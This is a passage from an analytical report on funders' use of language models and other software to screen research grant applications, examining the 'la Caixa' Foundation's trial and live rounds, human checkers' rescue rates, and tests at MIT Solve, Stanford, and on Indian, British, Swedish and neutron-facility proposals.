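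For the scheme as a whole, one wrongful rejection in 86 is a rate of 1.2 per cent. The upper 95 per cent limit, 4.7/*n* for a single error, is about 5.5 per cent. At that rate, a round of this size would lose nearly five of its 33 winners, and recall would be about 86 per cent instead of 97. Repeating the trial would narrow the range, but the foundation began using the screen the following year.

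### How steady the interview results are

All of this treats winning a grant as the sign of a good application, but the foundation's own figures give reason for caution. In the 2020 round, the remote reviewers' ranking of the finalists was almost no guide to the panel's. The average finalist moved 3.79 places out of 12 between the two rankings, or about 32 per cent of the list. If a panel ranks *n* finalists at random, the expected average move is (*n*² − 1)/(3*n*) places, which is 3.97 for 12 finalists.

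Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take the shift as a sign of how much the interviews matter, and they may be right. A panel learns things from meeting applicants that reviewers can't learn from a text. But the finalists are a narrow group of strong applications that are hard to rank consistently, so some of the shift is probably noise, and a different panel might have funded different finalists.

Models trained on the remote reviewers' scores can at best predict who will get an interview, and are unlikely to predict who will do well in it. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* reports a similar gap in its British tests, where the best model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores but only 0.17 with those of panel members. Reaching an interview is therefore a fairer test of the "la Caixa" screen than winning, and it offers 80 cases instead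 of 33. Since 47 finalists left without a grant, a screen that loses one winner might be expected to lose one or two unsuccessful finalists as well. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues checked the flags against the interview list and mention no other flagged finalists, though they don't say outright that there were none.

Interviews were easier to get in some fields than in others. Each subject area had 16 interview places in 2022, so about a quarter of the 63 applicants in cardiovascular and metabolic diseases got an interview, compared with about a tenth of the 163 in neuroscience. The foundation lists a single set of score thresholds for the models, with no adjustment by field. If application quality is similar across fields, an application just inside the bottom class is more likely to reach an interview in cardiovascular and metabolic diseases than in neuroscience, so a flag is more likely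 to be wrong in the cardiovascular field.

### Who reported the trial

The people who reported these results also built and ran the system. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues are foundation staff and employees of two of its suppliers, IThinkUPC and SIRIS Academic, and the foundation paid for the work. They disclose this and say they believe they have no competing interests. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe SIRIS's role as an external review of the process, but SIRIS staff co-wrote the Carbonell Cortés paper. The handbook's count of 86 rejections is not a separate check either, because Carbonell Cortés contributed to its case studies and the foundation is a partner in the project that produced it.

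To its credit, the team published a result that was awkward for it, but it gives no breakdown of the remote reviewers' scores for the 116 flagged applications. A breakdown would show whether most scored near the bottom or only just missed an interview, which would be far more informative than a count of winners. The foundation and IThinkUPC offer the trained models and aggregate results on request. They can't release the applications, so outsiders can't judge whether the two missed projects looked weak or only unfamiliar.

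## Results from live use of screening with a human check

The "la Caixa" Foundation began using its screen to reject applications in 2023. In the two live rounds with published counts, human checkers overturned more than a third of the screen's flags. Only one of the applications they reinstated is known to have reached an interview, and it did not win a grant. Far less evidence exists about the applications they agreed to reject.

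### The rounds since 2023

In 2023 the algorithm flagged 98 of 493 applications, according to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues. The checkers rescued 35 of these and rejected the other 63. The next published counts, in *Nature*'s article *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, are for the 2025 round. The algorithm flagged 122 of 714 applications, and the checkers rescued 46 and rejected 76. The remaining 638 went to full peer review, and the foundation funded 34, the same number that CaixaResearch lists for that round.

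| Round | Applications | Flagged | Rescued | Rescue rate | Removed, as share of all applications | Known fate of the rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (shadow trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 26% | 16% (not acted on) | None reached an interview |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 36% | 13% | One reached an interview; none funded |
| 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
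| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 38% | 11% | Not published |
| 2026 | 800 | Not published | Not published | Unknown | 10% at most | Not published |

The foundation does not seem to have published any counts for 2024. Science|Business reported that the model screened out around one in six applications to a biomedical call, but this could be either the share the model flagged or the share rejected after the human check. One in six fits both the share flagged in 2025 (17 per cent) and the share that the checkers agreed to reject in the 2022 trial (16 per cent).

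For 2026, CaixaResearch reports 800 applications submitted and 721 evaluated. The screen removed at most the other 79, and probably fewer, since some applications fail the formal checks every year. If the algorithm again flagged 17 per cent of applications, the human checkers must have reinstated at least 42 per cent of those, but it may have flagged fewer. fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, describes the 2026 check as an algorithm followed by two human evaluators, so the method seems to have stayed the same. Screening for the 2027 round is due to finish in December 2026.

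The screen has not kept pace with demand. Applications rose by 221 between 2023 and 2025, about three times the number that the screen removed in 2025. Full peer review therefore handled 638 applications in 2025 and 721 in 2026, up from 430 in 2023. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of proposals still reaching peer review are immature. If that applies to the 2023 round, about 130 weak applications got through, twice as many as the screen removed.

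Live use also seems limited to this one programme. The "la Caixa" Foundation's guidelines for its separate HealthCare Research Call describe only a check of format and rules before peer review. A new call has no past applications to train a model on.

### How the rescued applications fared in 2023

There were around 80 interviews and 430 applications in full peer review in 2023, so an average application had a 19 per cent chance of an interview. If the 35 rescued applications had been average, six or seven would have reached interview. Only one did, and the chance of one or fewer interviews among 35 average applications is below 1 per cent.

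That is good evidence for the algorithm, because the checkers had found these flagged applications the most promising, and they still did much worse than the rest. The checkers' record is less impressive, since 34 of their 35 rescues were needless. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite the remaining rescue, along with the mistakes in the 2022 trial, as a sign of how important the checkers are. That rescue is the only one in any round known to have put an applicant on the shortlist, but the foundation would have funded the same projects without it.

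One of the 35 rescued applications reached interviews. At that rate, about two of the 63 applications whose rejections were confirmed would also have done so, or fewer if the checkers had some skill in choosing which to rescue. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single success. The upper 95 per cent limit on the rate is about 13 per cent, or eight of the 63.

Better evidence comes from the applications that only one or two of the three models marked down, which went straight to full peer review without a human check. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report in a footnote that only one of these reached an interview in 2023, and it was not funded. They don't give the size of the group, but in the 2022 trial it was 100 out of 546 applications. The same proportion in 2023 would be about 90 applications, of which 17 would have reached interviews at the average rate.

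Applications that all three models marked down should generally be weaker than those on which the models disagreed. If so, no more than about one in 90 of the 63 confirmed rejections would be expected to have reached interview. The foundation therefore probably lost at most one interview, with an upper limit of about three on the same assumptions. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take the footnote result as a sign that other flagging rules would also be reliable, and it does suggest that the foundation could flag many more applications without losing many finalists.

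The main weakness is the assumption that applications are worse when all the models mark them down than when the models disagree. The models may share blind spots, and in 2022 all three marked down an unusual application that went on to win a grant. The applications on which the models disagreed are therefore a good guide to how many ordinary applications the screen wrongly rejects, but not how many unusual ones.

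### Why the rescue rate has not fallen

Yearly retraining on more data should produce fewer doubtful flags. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that checkers must be able to report problems with the system, such as having to rescue a disproportionately high number of applications.

The sample is too small to show a trend within live use. The difference between the two rounds' rescue rates, 36 and 38 per cent, has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The evidence for a rise since the trial is a little stronger. The rescue rate was 37 per cent across the two live rounds, against 26 per cent in 2022, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. That calculation may overstate the evidence because it treats each decision as independent. A small group of checkers made all the decisions, so one or two newcomers with a different temperament could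 move the rate by several points.

The 2023 results suggest that the algorithm was not flagging many strong applications, since only one of the 35 rescued ones reached an interview. The model may still have been imprecise, flagging mediocre applications when it was supposed to find the worst. Such applications could seem good enough to make a checker hesitate but still fall short of the shortlist, as nearly all the rescued ones did. The reviewers' scores for the 35 would show whether this happened. If most scored above 5.54, the top of the bottom class that year, the flags were wrong by the foundation's own definition, even though none of these applications won funding.

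Greater leniency among the checkers fits the timing better. At the workshop after the 2022 trial, they learned that they had rejected two eventual winners, and the foundation encouraged them to act on their doubts. From 2023 their decisions had consequences for applicants. A small change in attitude would have been enough to produce the new rate, because either of the two checkers can rescue an application alone. If they doubted flags independently and equally often, each doubted about 14 per cent of flags in 2022, 20 per cent in 2023 and 21 per cent in 2025.

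Retraining the models on their own rejections could also cause drift, but this cannot explain the initial rise. Every application in the archive before the 2023 round had gone through full peer review, so the models that produced the 36 per cent rate had not yet learned from their own rejections. Drift could have affected the 2025 models, though probably not by much. Of the seven earlier rounds, each with roughly 500 to 700 applications, only those in 2023 and 2024 had added screened-out applications to the archive. If the 2024 screen removed about as many as the 2023 screen, screened-out applications made up 3 or 4 per cent of the archive. The effect will grow as each round adds more.

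The pool of applicants has also changed. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for the 2025 round, nobody whose application had scored below 5.50 in the previous year's peer review could lead a new one. That threshold is almost the same as the upper limit of the models' lowest class. The rule therefore excludes many of the people whose next applications the algorithm would have been most likely to flag and the checkers would have found easiest to judge. Without those applications, a larger share of the flagged ones would be borderline, so the rescue rate could stay high, or even rise, with the same models and equally strict checkers. The rule would also help explain why the share of applications flagged fell from 20 per cent in 2023 to 17 per cent in 2025. Applicants' use of AI to polish weak proposals might have the same two effects, but nobody has tested that on these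 applications.

Leniency is the best explanation for the rise between the trial and 2023, and a stronger pool may have helped to keep the rate up since then. A useful test would be to count how many of the 46 applications rescued in 2025 reached an interview. If several did, the algorithm was flagging serious contenders for rejection. If almost none did, the checkers were again giving weak applications the benefit of the doubt. Counting grants would be less informative, because only 5 per cent of the reviewed applications won one, so even 46 average applications would have about an 8 per cent chance of winning none.

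Public access to the algorithm could make later rates harder to compare with these. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, listed it among the foundation's planned developments. Applicants might run their drafts through the algorithm and revise them until it no longer flagged them. It would then flag fewer applications, even if the science in them had not improved.

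### The applications the checkers rejected

Across the 2023 and 2025 rounds, the checkers confirmed 139 rejections. The foundation has published no evidence on how any of these proposals would have fared in full peer review. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation told *Nature* that it was removing "proposals that have no chance of being finally selected". The live rounds cannot test this claim, but the 2022 trial contradicts it, because one proposal whose rejection was confirmed in that trial won a grant.

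Newman-Griffis and colleagues write that the system "self-evaluates", meaning that each rejected application counts as a win because it needs no further human work. This is a reasonable way to count the labour saved, but it does not test accuracy, since a wrongful rejection would save as much work as a correct one.

An appeals process would reveal some errors. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argued that the foundation must set one up because the checkers make only a superficial evaluation and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. The 2025 rules refer applicants to that paper for details of the screen but rule out any appeal. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that applicants can opt out of the screening. This offers some protection to those who expect the algorithm to misjudge them, but they have to decide before they know whether it has.

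Until recently, a rejection at this stage did not prevent applicants from taking part in later rounds. This was explicit in the 2025 rules. But if the checkers instead sent an application to full peer review and it scored below 5.50, its leader was barred from leading an application the next year. Needlessly overturning a rejection could therefore harm the applicant as well as add to the reviewers' work.

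The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025), the announcement of that year's call, removed this difference by extending the one-year bar to applicants whom the screen rejects. The bar covers the project leader and the principal investigators at partner organisations, so one confirmed rejection of a large consortium can stop five researchers from leading an application in the next round. The foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) keeps this rule and raises from 5.50 to 6.00 the score that reviewed applicants need to avoid a bar.

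A wrongly rejected project leader now misses two rounds on the basis of a brief look by two people. The bar also removes useful evidence. When rejected applicants could return the next year, the foundation could see how their new applications scored in full peer review. If many scored well, that would have been a reason to doubt the earlier rejections, though an extra year's work might have explained some of the improvement.

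### A three-way verdict at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for technology projects with a social purpose, later checked some of its software's outright rejections. Its applications describe products and services, so the results may not carry over to research funding. The software estimates the probability that an application will pass the first stage of screening, then marks it "pass", "fail" or "to review". Applications marked "pass" move on, those marked "fail" are rejected, and staff decide on the rest.

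MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* gives results from the tool's first year of live use, but not the share of applications in each group, so readers cannot calculate how many applications the tool rejected or how much reading it saved. Staff turned down 73 per cent of the "to review" applications in health, 72 per cent in learning, 65 per cent in climate and 59 per cent in economic prosperity. They therefore let through 27 to 41 per cent, a range that happens to include both rescue rates at "la Caixa".

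The resemblance is a coincidence, because staff at MIT Solve were not overturning the tool's decisions. The tool marks an application "to review" when the result is too uncertain for a recommendation. The share of these applications that staff let through depends heavily on where MIT Solve sets the two cut-offs. If it reduced the lower cut-off, the tool would fail fewer applications outright, and more weak ones would land in the "to review" group. Staff would then let through a smaller share of that group, even if neither they nor the tool had become better or worse.

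The equivalent of a rescue rate would be the share of outright fails that people would have passed. MIT Solve's audit comes close to measuring this. People rechecked 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed. In the other two, it had failed an application that people passed. When the reviewers looked at those two again, they decided that the tool had been right about one. They still thought the other should have passed, but agreed that it would not have reached the semi-finals.

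This is somewhat reassuring, but MIT Solve does not say how many of the 80 were fails. If half were, people initially disagreed with 5 per cent of them, a far lower rate than at "la Caixa". A lower rate is to be expected because the tool fails only the clearest cases and leaves the doubtful ones to staff. The audit found no lost semi-finalists, but if there were 40 fails, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of such losses would be about 7.5 per cent. Also, the wrongly failed application was judged not good enough for the semi-finals only in hindsight, whereas the "la Caixa" trial had the result of a real competition.

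Only 3 per cent of the "to review" applications became semi-finalists, and under 1 per cent became finalists or winners. Staff had let through roughly a third of the group, so about one in ten of those reached the semi-finals. MIT Solve suggests it could raise the cut-off and let the tool reject more applications without a human check. That may be right, but the average for the whole group is not enough to justify it. At that rate, 15 out of 500 "to review" applications would become semi-finalists, and the change would be safe only if few of those 15 had the lowest estimated probabilities. MIT Solve has the data to check this. A single cut-off might also affect subjects differently, since staff let through a much larger share in economic prosperity than in health.

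The tool's verdicts were better than its reasons for them. Staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong in 53 per cent of the applications that both they and the tool failed. The mistakes mostly concerned the project's fit with the competition and its use of technology. The tool's written explanations were somewhat better, and staff judged 63 per cent of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A checker who relied on the stated reasons would often look for the wrong weakness, even in an application that deserved to fail.

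### Stanford's shortlisting test

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, has tried a design in which people read every application and AI provides a second opinion. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year, and reviewers who are not specialists in each topic cut these to about 15. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes the set of AI agents the funder built to do the same job. Some agents review the literature around each proposal and assess it from an academic's or a practitioner's point of view. Another compares proposals two at a time and picks the stronger. More than a thousand of these comparisons are combined into a ranking, using the method that rates chess players.

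In a test on over 200 applications from four years of past decisions, the AI was as good as the human reviewers at identifying the proposals that had won funding. The comparison favoured the humans, because their rankings had helped decide which proposals could win. The test would have counted it as a mistake if the AI had ranked highly a good proposal that the reviewers had left off the shortlist. The comparison may also have favoured the AI in another way, because projects funded several years ago tend to leave traces in publications and on websites, which agents that search the literature might find.

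Stanford Impact Labs also ran the AI alongside its 2025–2026 round. The reviewers first assessed each proposal as usual, and the people in charge then saw the AI's reports before they settled the shortlist. The reports affected some decisions on borderline proposals by raising points that the reviewers had missed, but Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say how many decisions changed. The AI was not used to flag proposals, so there were no rescues to count. At "la Caixa", by contrast, the checkers see the AI's flag before they assess a proposal, which matters for automation bias.

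## Tests on past funding decisions: how many winners a screen would have removed

A funder can test a screen without risk to applicants by running it on applications it has already decided. It then counts how many human-selected applications the screen would have flagged. These tests involve no checkers, so they produce no rescue rates, but they measure how many wrong flags checkers would have to catch.

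In a test on Indian proposals, a language model flagged more than half of those a committee had selected, while a simpler keyword method flagged about a fifth. The largest test, on British applications, did not count wrong flags, but its results imply that a language model that flagged the fifth of applications it rated weakest would wrongly flag about a tenth of the strongest fifth.

### A first sift in India

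Nagarajappa and colleagues tested software on 959 proposals to a national programme that preferred policy research to technology development. The software judged whether each proposal fitted the call, mainly from its stated objectives. A committee had selected 323 of the proposals and rejected 636. Selected proposals still had to pass expert peer review, so a wrongly flagged proposal was one that deserved a proper reading but might well not have won funding.

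The simpler method is named after TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way of weighting words in search software. TF-IDF gives the most weight to words that a document repeats often and few other documents contain. A word's weight in a document is the number of times it appears there, multiplied by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If "research" appears in all 959 proposals, its weight is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If "tariff" appears in only ten, each use is worth about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 95.9), and a proposal that uses it five times gets a weight of about 23.

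In this test, Nagarajappa and colleagues wrote lists of keywords that reflected the programme's priorities, and the software sorted proposals by whether they matched. They used the TF-IDF weights only to represent and explore the texts, not to decide which proposals to flag.

The unnamed language model had to answer yes or no to whether a proposal's objectives matched set themes. Fixed rules also excluded any proposal containing certain phrases outside the programme's scope.

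| | Keyword lists | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals flagged, out of 959 | 589 | 715 |
| Wrong flags, out of 323 selected proposals | 68 | 175 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Recall if the same number were flagged at random | 39% | 25% |
| Rejected proposals let through, out of 636 | 115 | 96 |

Both methods did better than chance, but the keyword lists were the better screen. The language model removed 19 more proposals that the committee had rejected than the keyword lists did, but also 107 more that the committee had selected.

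### Why the keyword lists did better

Part of the difference arises because the language model was stricter, flagging 126 more proposals. The bell-curve model used earlier for strict and lenient checkers gives a rough estimate that the language model's recall would have been about 62 per cent if it had been relaxed to flag only 589 proposals. Strictness would then explain about half of the gap, and the rest would come from the language model being worse at telling suitable proposals from unsuitable ones.

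The exclusion rules may have caused some of those errors. For example, a rule against drone technology could exclude a policy research proposal on how cities should regulate drones, regardless of how the model assessed its objectives. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't say how many of the 175 wrong flags came from the rules rather than the model.

The keyword lists had an advantage because they were written for this programme. Nagarajappa and colleagues describe no separate set of proposals for testing them. If they adjusted the lists using the same 959 proposals, recall would probably be lower than 79 per cent on next year's proposals.

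They say they did not set out to compare particular language models, and that other models or prompts might perform differently. Their result is good evidence that a funder can set up a language model badly enough to lose half of the suitable proposals, but much weaker evidence that language models are bad at judging fit.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of fault, such as an inflated budget or an unrealistic timetable, in six real applications to Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to review the altered versions. It readily detected poor alignment but mostly missed problems with clarity. It found more faults when it reviewed the application in sections than when it read everything at once. Having it play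 five reviewers with different outlooks, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, took far more computing and worked no better than a single reading.

Planting faults lets the researchers know the right answer without relying on a past decision. But the detection rate doesn't show how often the model objects to a sound application, and those objections reduce a screen's recall.

### How much checkers would have to repair

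With checkers, recall depends on the software's own recall, *R*, and the share of wrong flags that the checkers overturn, *h*:

recall with checkers = *R* + (1 − *R*) × *h*

If checkers on the Indian programme caught half of the wrong flags, recall would rise from 79 to 89 per cent with the keyword lists and from 46 to 73 per cent with the language model. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to catch about three quarters of the keyword lists' wrong flags, or nine in ten of the language model's. They would also have to read many proposals, since the keyword lists flagged 61 per cent of all proposals and the language model 75 per cent.

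The rescue rate would barely reflect the difference. Suppose the checkers overturn half of the wrong flags and 20 per cent of the correct ones. The rescue rate would be 23 per cent with the keyword lists and 27 per cent with the language model, but the programme would lose 34 suitable proposals with the lists and about 88 with the model.

A less laborious improvement would be to flag a proposal only if both methods reject it, much as "la Caixa" requires its three models to agree. The two methods agreed in rejecting 495 proposals. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't report how many of these the committee had selected, but it can't be more than the 68 that the keyword lists missed. If the methods made their errors independently, it would be about 37, for a recall of 89 per cent. That would match the recall of the keyword lists with checkers who catch half the errors, while still flagging just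 over half of the proposals. The methods probably share some errors, so the true recall is likely to be lower.

### Ranking 2,267 British applications

Thelwall and colleagues tested whether language models can judge merit, which is harder than judging fit. They used 2,267 applications from four calls in 2023 open to any topic, two run by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). They compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and two "reasoning" models, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, which work through a problem before answering.

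All six are open-weight models, which a funder can download and run on its own machines. UKRI required this for confidentiality and kept the applications in a secure system cut off from the internet. Each Gemma model produced ten scores, five with a short set of instructions and five with a long one, using a differently worded request for each of the five. The reasoning models used only the long instructions, for five scores each, because they were so slow.

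The largest Gemma model did best. Its rank correlation with individual reviewers' scores was 0.19, ranging from 0.17 to 0.20 across the four calls, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with reviewers' average scores was 0.26, but that isn't comparable with the 0.24 because an average is less noisy than a single score and so easier to predict.

The model did much worse when its scores were compared with those of the funding panels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of individual panel members, while panel members' scores had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. Two features of the process put the model at a disadvantage in this comparison. Only applications that had already done well with reviewers reached the panel, and a narrow group is harder to rank. The panel members faced the same difficulty, but they had all seen the same reviewers' scores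 and comments, which would have brought their scores closer together.

The model also received only the sections of each application on the project's vision and approach. UKRI did not supply those on the team, ethics or costs, though the model was still instructed to consider them. Thelwall and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as conservative.

### What a correlation of 0.26 means for the weakest applications

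Thelwall and colleagues suggest that language models might help to identify the weakest applications for fast-track rejection. They calculated that the best model would pick the application reviewers preferred from a random pair 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A model this weak may still be useful as a screen, because keeping the strongest applications out of the flagged group is easier than choosing between random pairs. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that the model's bottom fifth would contain about 10 per cent of the reviewers' top fifth, compared with 20 per cent for a random fifth.

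The same method can show how well people would do the job. The table assumes three reviewers per application and a correlation of 0.24 between any two of them. Standard formulas for averaging then give the correlation that one extra reviewer, or a second group of three, would have with the first three. (As a check, the formula turns the model's 0.19 with individual reviewers into 0.26 with an average of three, which is what Thelwall and colleagues measured.)

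| Who picks the bottom fifth | Correlation with the average of three reviewers | Share of the top fifth wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 10% |
| One extra reviewer | 0.34 | 8% |
| A second group of three reviewers | 0.49 | 4% |
| A perfect predictor of reviewers' long-run average | 0.70 | 1% |

By this estimate, the model screens almost as well as one expert who reads the application. But one expert is not a very good screener, and either would make many more errors than a second full review. The last row shows that disagreement among reviewers doesn't fully explain the model's errors. Software that perfectly predicted what a very large group of reviewers would think would rarely put an application in the bottom fifth if even three of those reviewers had rated it a top one.

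The more applications a funder flags, the more of the reviewers' top fifth it would lose. With the same correlation, flagging the bottom 5 per cent would lose about 2 per cent of that top fifth, flagging the bottom 10 per cent would lose about 4 per cent, and flagging the bottom 40 per cent would lose about a quarter. In the smaller EPSRC call, which had 524 applications, flagging the bottom fifth would give checkers 105 applications to read, about 11 of them from the reviewers' top fifth.

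These estimates are also compatible with the "la Caixa" shadow trial. A model with a correlation of 0.26 that flagged 21 per cent of applications would flag, on average, two or three of 33 winners. The foundation's models flagged one, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The main weakness of the estimates is that they assume a bell curve. A correlation summarises the whole ranking, so two models with the same correlation can differ in which applications they rank lowest. A model that reliably identified hopeless applications would be a good screen even if it couldn't sort the rest. Another with the same correlation might sort most applications fairly well but put a few brilliant, unusual ones last. Thelwall and colleagues could have settled this by counting how many highly rated applications the model ranked in its bottom tenth or fifth. They measured performance only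 by correlation, so their suggestion about fast-track rejection is plausible but untested.

### Swedish fellowships and neutron beams

Few tests of this kind exist because unsuccessful applications are usually confidential, but Swedish law gives the public access to official documents. Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for medical research fellowships from 1994, which Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had made famous with a 1997 study of bias in peer review. They translated the Swedish texts, removed personal information and had six open-weight models score each application five times. They repeatedly reminded the models that the year was 1994.

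The correlation with the experts' average scores was 0.22 across the models. The highest was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B when it read only the title and summary, compared with 0.24 when it read the full text. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. For example, a model might recognize topics or methods that experts in a field tend to value.

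Expert panels agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.62, but that figure comes from only 26 applications scored by two panels, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.32 to 0.81. The panels also had information that the models lacked, including who the applicants were.

The models agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the experts, which suggests they make some of the same mistakes, as the "la Caixa" models may. Still, averaging across the models seemed to improve the results slightly.

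*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger agreement in 20 rounds of proposals for experiment time on three instruments at the Spallation Neutron Source, a physics facility in Tennessee. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better proposal in every possible pair within a round, then turned the wins and losses into a ranking. A round of 50 proposals takes 1,225 comparisons. No panel would have time for that many, but they would cost less than $6 with the model.

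The correlation between the software's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically around 0.6. At 0.6, the software's bottom fifth would contain about 2 per cent of the proposals in the human ranking's top fifth. Tie-breaking may have raised the correlations a little, because Ding and colleagues used the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking and the model's scores to break ties in the human ranking.

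They also report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 when they leave out the 10 per cent of proposals on which the model and the reviewers disagreed most. Picking out those proposals is a sensible way to find cases for a committee to look at again, but a funder judging a screen should ignore the higher figure, because it excludes cases such as an excellent proposal that the software ranks near the bottom.

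It is unclear why the American results are so much better than the British ones. Comparing pairs may work better than giving scores, or Gemini may be a better judge than Gemma. The American task may also be easier, since the proposals are for the same instrument and much shorter than a grant application. Testing pairwise comparison on the British applications would help separate these explanations.

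### Newer models and the missing triage results

The named models that judged proposals in these tests all date from 2025, and most are small enough to run on modest hardware. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, particularly at reasoning about long documents, but no published test on past grant applications seems to have used them.

The nearest evidence is from *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, in which ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated research abstracts. The models agreed moderately with human experts on overall quality but much less on the more subjective criteria. These models are from 2025, and an abstract describes research but doesn't have to justify funding it.

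Newer models may well do better, and the gap between 0.26 and 0.70 in the table leaves plenty of room for improvement. But a model's general ability has been an imperfect guide so far. In the British test, the smallest Gemma model did much worse than the largest, yet both reasoning models did consistently worse than the largest Gemma despite having more parameters. The reasoning models had only five scores to average, but that explains little of the difference, because Gemma's correlation fell only from 0.26 to 0.24 with five. A funder that has to keep applications on its own machines can't use the leading commercial models, though it can use newer open ones.

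The Open University, Sheffield and Salford project that produced the British study should also test triage directly. The Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, which announced the project's grant of about £200,000, listed triage of low-quality proposals first among four uses of AI that the team would test. The team planned to simulate real panels with funded and unfunded UKRI applications and measure how AI affected decisions, speed and reviewers' workload. It aimed to deliver a blueprint for funders by October 2026.

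No triage results appear to have been published by early December 2026. In late November, the University of Sheffield's project page, *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, listed only the British and Swedish scoring studies and still gave simulating review with AI scores as an aim. The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience* (2026) announces a follow-on project, the Grant Reviewing AI Toolkit, which will let UKRI explore options such as AI-assisted shortlisting and see how they would change the ranking of proposals and the amount of reviewing. This project could supply the missing count of strong applications at the bottom of the model's ranking.

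### Past decisions as an answer key

All these tests except the one with planted faults treat past human decisions as correct. Reviewers often disagree, as the studies of NIH applications showed, so these tests make software look worse than it is. In the British test, for example, about 10 per cent of the top fifth would fall in the model's bottom fifth if three reviewers chose the top fifth, but about 7 per cent would if a very large group of reviewers chose it. The 3-point difference comes from the three reviewers' errors, which the test counts against the model.

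Testing software on past funding decisions makes it look more accurate than it is if it shares the reviewers' prejudices. If both undervalue a kind of research, the test counts each flag against that research as correct. A larger archive would not reveal the problem, since it would contain more of the same decisions.

Ding and colleagues compared a model's rankings of accepted proposals with human reviewers' rankings, scoring each from 0 to 1 by how highly it placed the proposals that produced the most papers. A ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5. For one instrument, the model's ranking averaged 0.48 and the human ranking 0.47. For another, they averaged 0.54 and 0.51. The model was no worse than the reviewers, as Ding and colleagues say, but on these figures neither was much better than chance. The test also leaves out rejected proposals, which had no experiments to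 publish.

A model may also have seen some of the funding outcomes in its training data, a risk that also applied to the Stanford Impact Labs test. *Demystifying Funding* (2026), a dataset of British research funding, matched only 27 per cent of applications to a project in UKRI's public database, mainly because the database omits unfunded applications. A model trained on that database could identify some winners without judging their merits. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely to have affected their results, because language models rarely retain details of even highly cited papers. The risk is greater for larger models, which retain more. Funders can reduce it by testing a model on applications decided after its training ended.

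Old applications may also be a poor guide to new ones. The British applications date from 2023 and the Swedish ones from 1994. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of American grant proposals, which found that the use of language models to write them rose sharply from 2023 and made the ideas less original and more generic. If software recognised weak applications partly by their clumsy writing, that sign will be less useful now that applicants can polish their text with AI. A funder would need to repeat the test on recent applications before relying on the recall it measured on old ones.

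## Experiments on how reviewers respond to an algorithm's verdict

A human check adds little if checkers reject an application mainly because the software did. In the experiment most similar to grant checking, screeners who could not see an AI's verdict passed 62 per cent of the applications it would have rejected. That share fell to 40 per cent when screeners could see the verdict. They still overruled the AI often, and their choices improved on average. Written reasons from the AI made people agree with it more but did not improve their decisions further.

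### Whether to tell checkers about the flag

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that, after the 2022 trial at "la Caixa", the checkers said that knowing an algorithm had already discarded an application might stop them from approaching it neutrally. They discussed not being told. The foundation accepted that the problem is real, because agreeing with an algorithm spares a checker from having to justify her own decision. It gave two reasons for telling them anyway. The first was that hiding the flag would defeat the purpose of a check based on reasonable doubt and leave the checkers with as much work as a full review. The second was that a needless rescue does far less harm than a wrongful rejection, so it encourages checkers to rescue an application when in reasonable doubt.

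The first reason is partly right. A checker who knows about the flag only has to judge whether the rejection looks safe, while one who doesn't know has to assess the application from scratch. But this assessment doesn't have to be a full review, because a funder can ask whether the application deserves expert reviewers' time, which people can answer in a few minutes.

The larger burden would be reading the applications a funder would have to add. Checkers who receive only flagged applications will soon realize they are flagged, so hiding the flag means mixing in unflagged ones. With 122 flags, as in the 2025 round, adding an equal number of unflagged applications would give two checkers another 244 short readings between them. The whole screen saved about 228 full reviews that year. Adding fewer unflagged applications would reduce the extra reading but make it easier for checkers to guess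 which applications were flagged.

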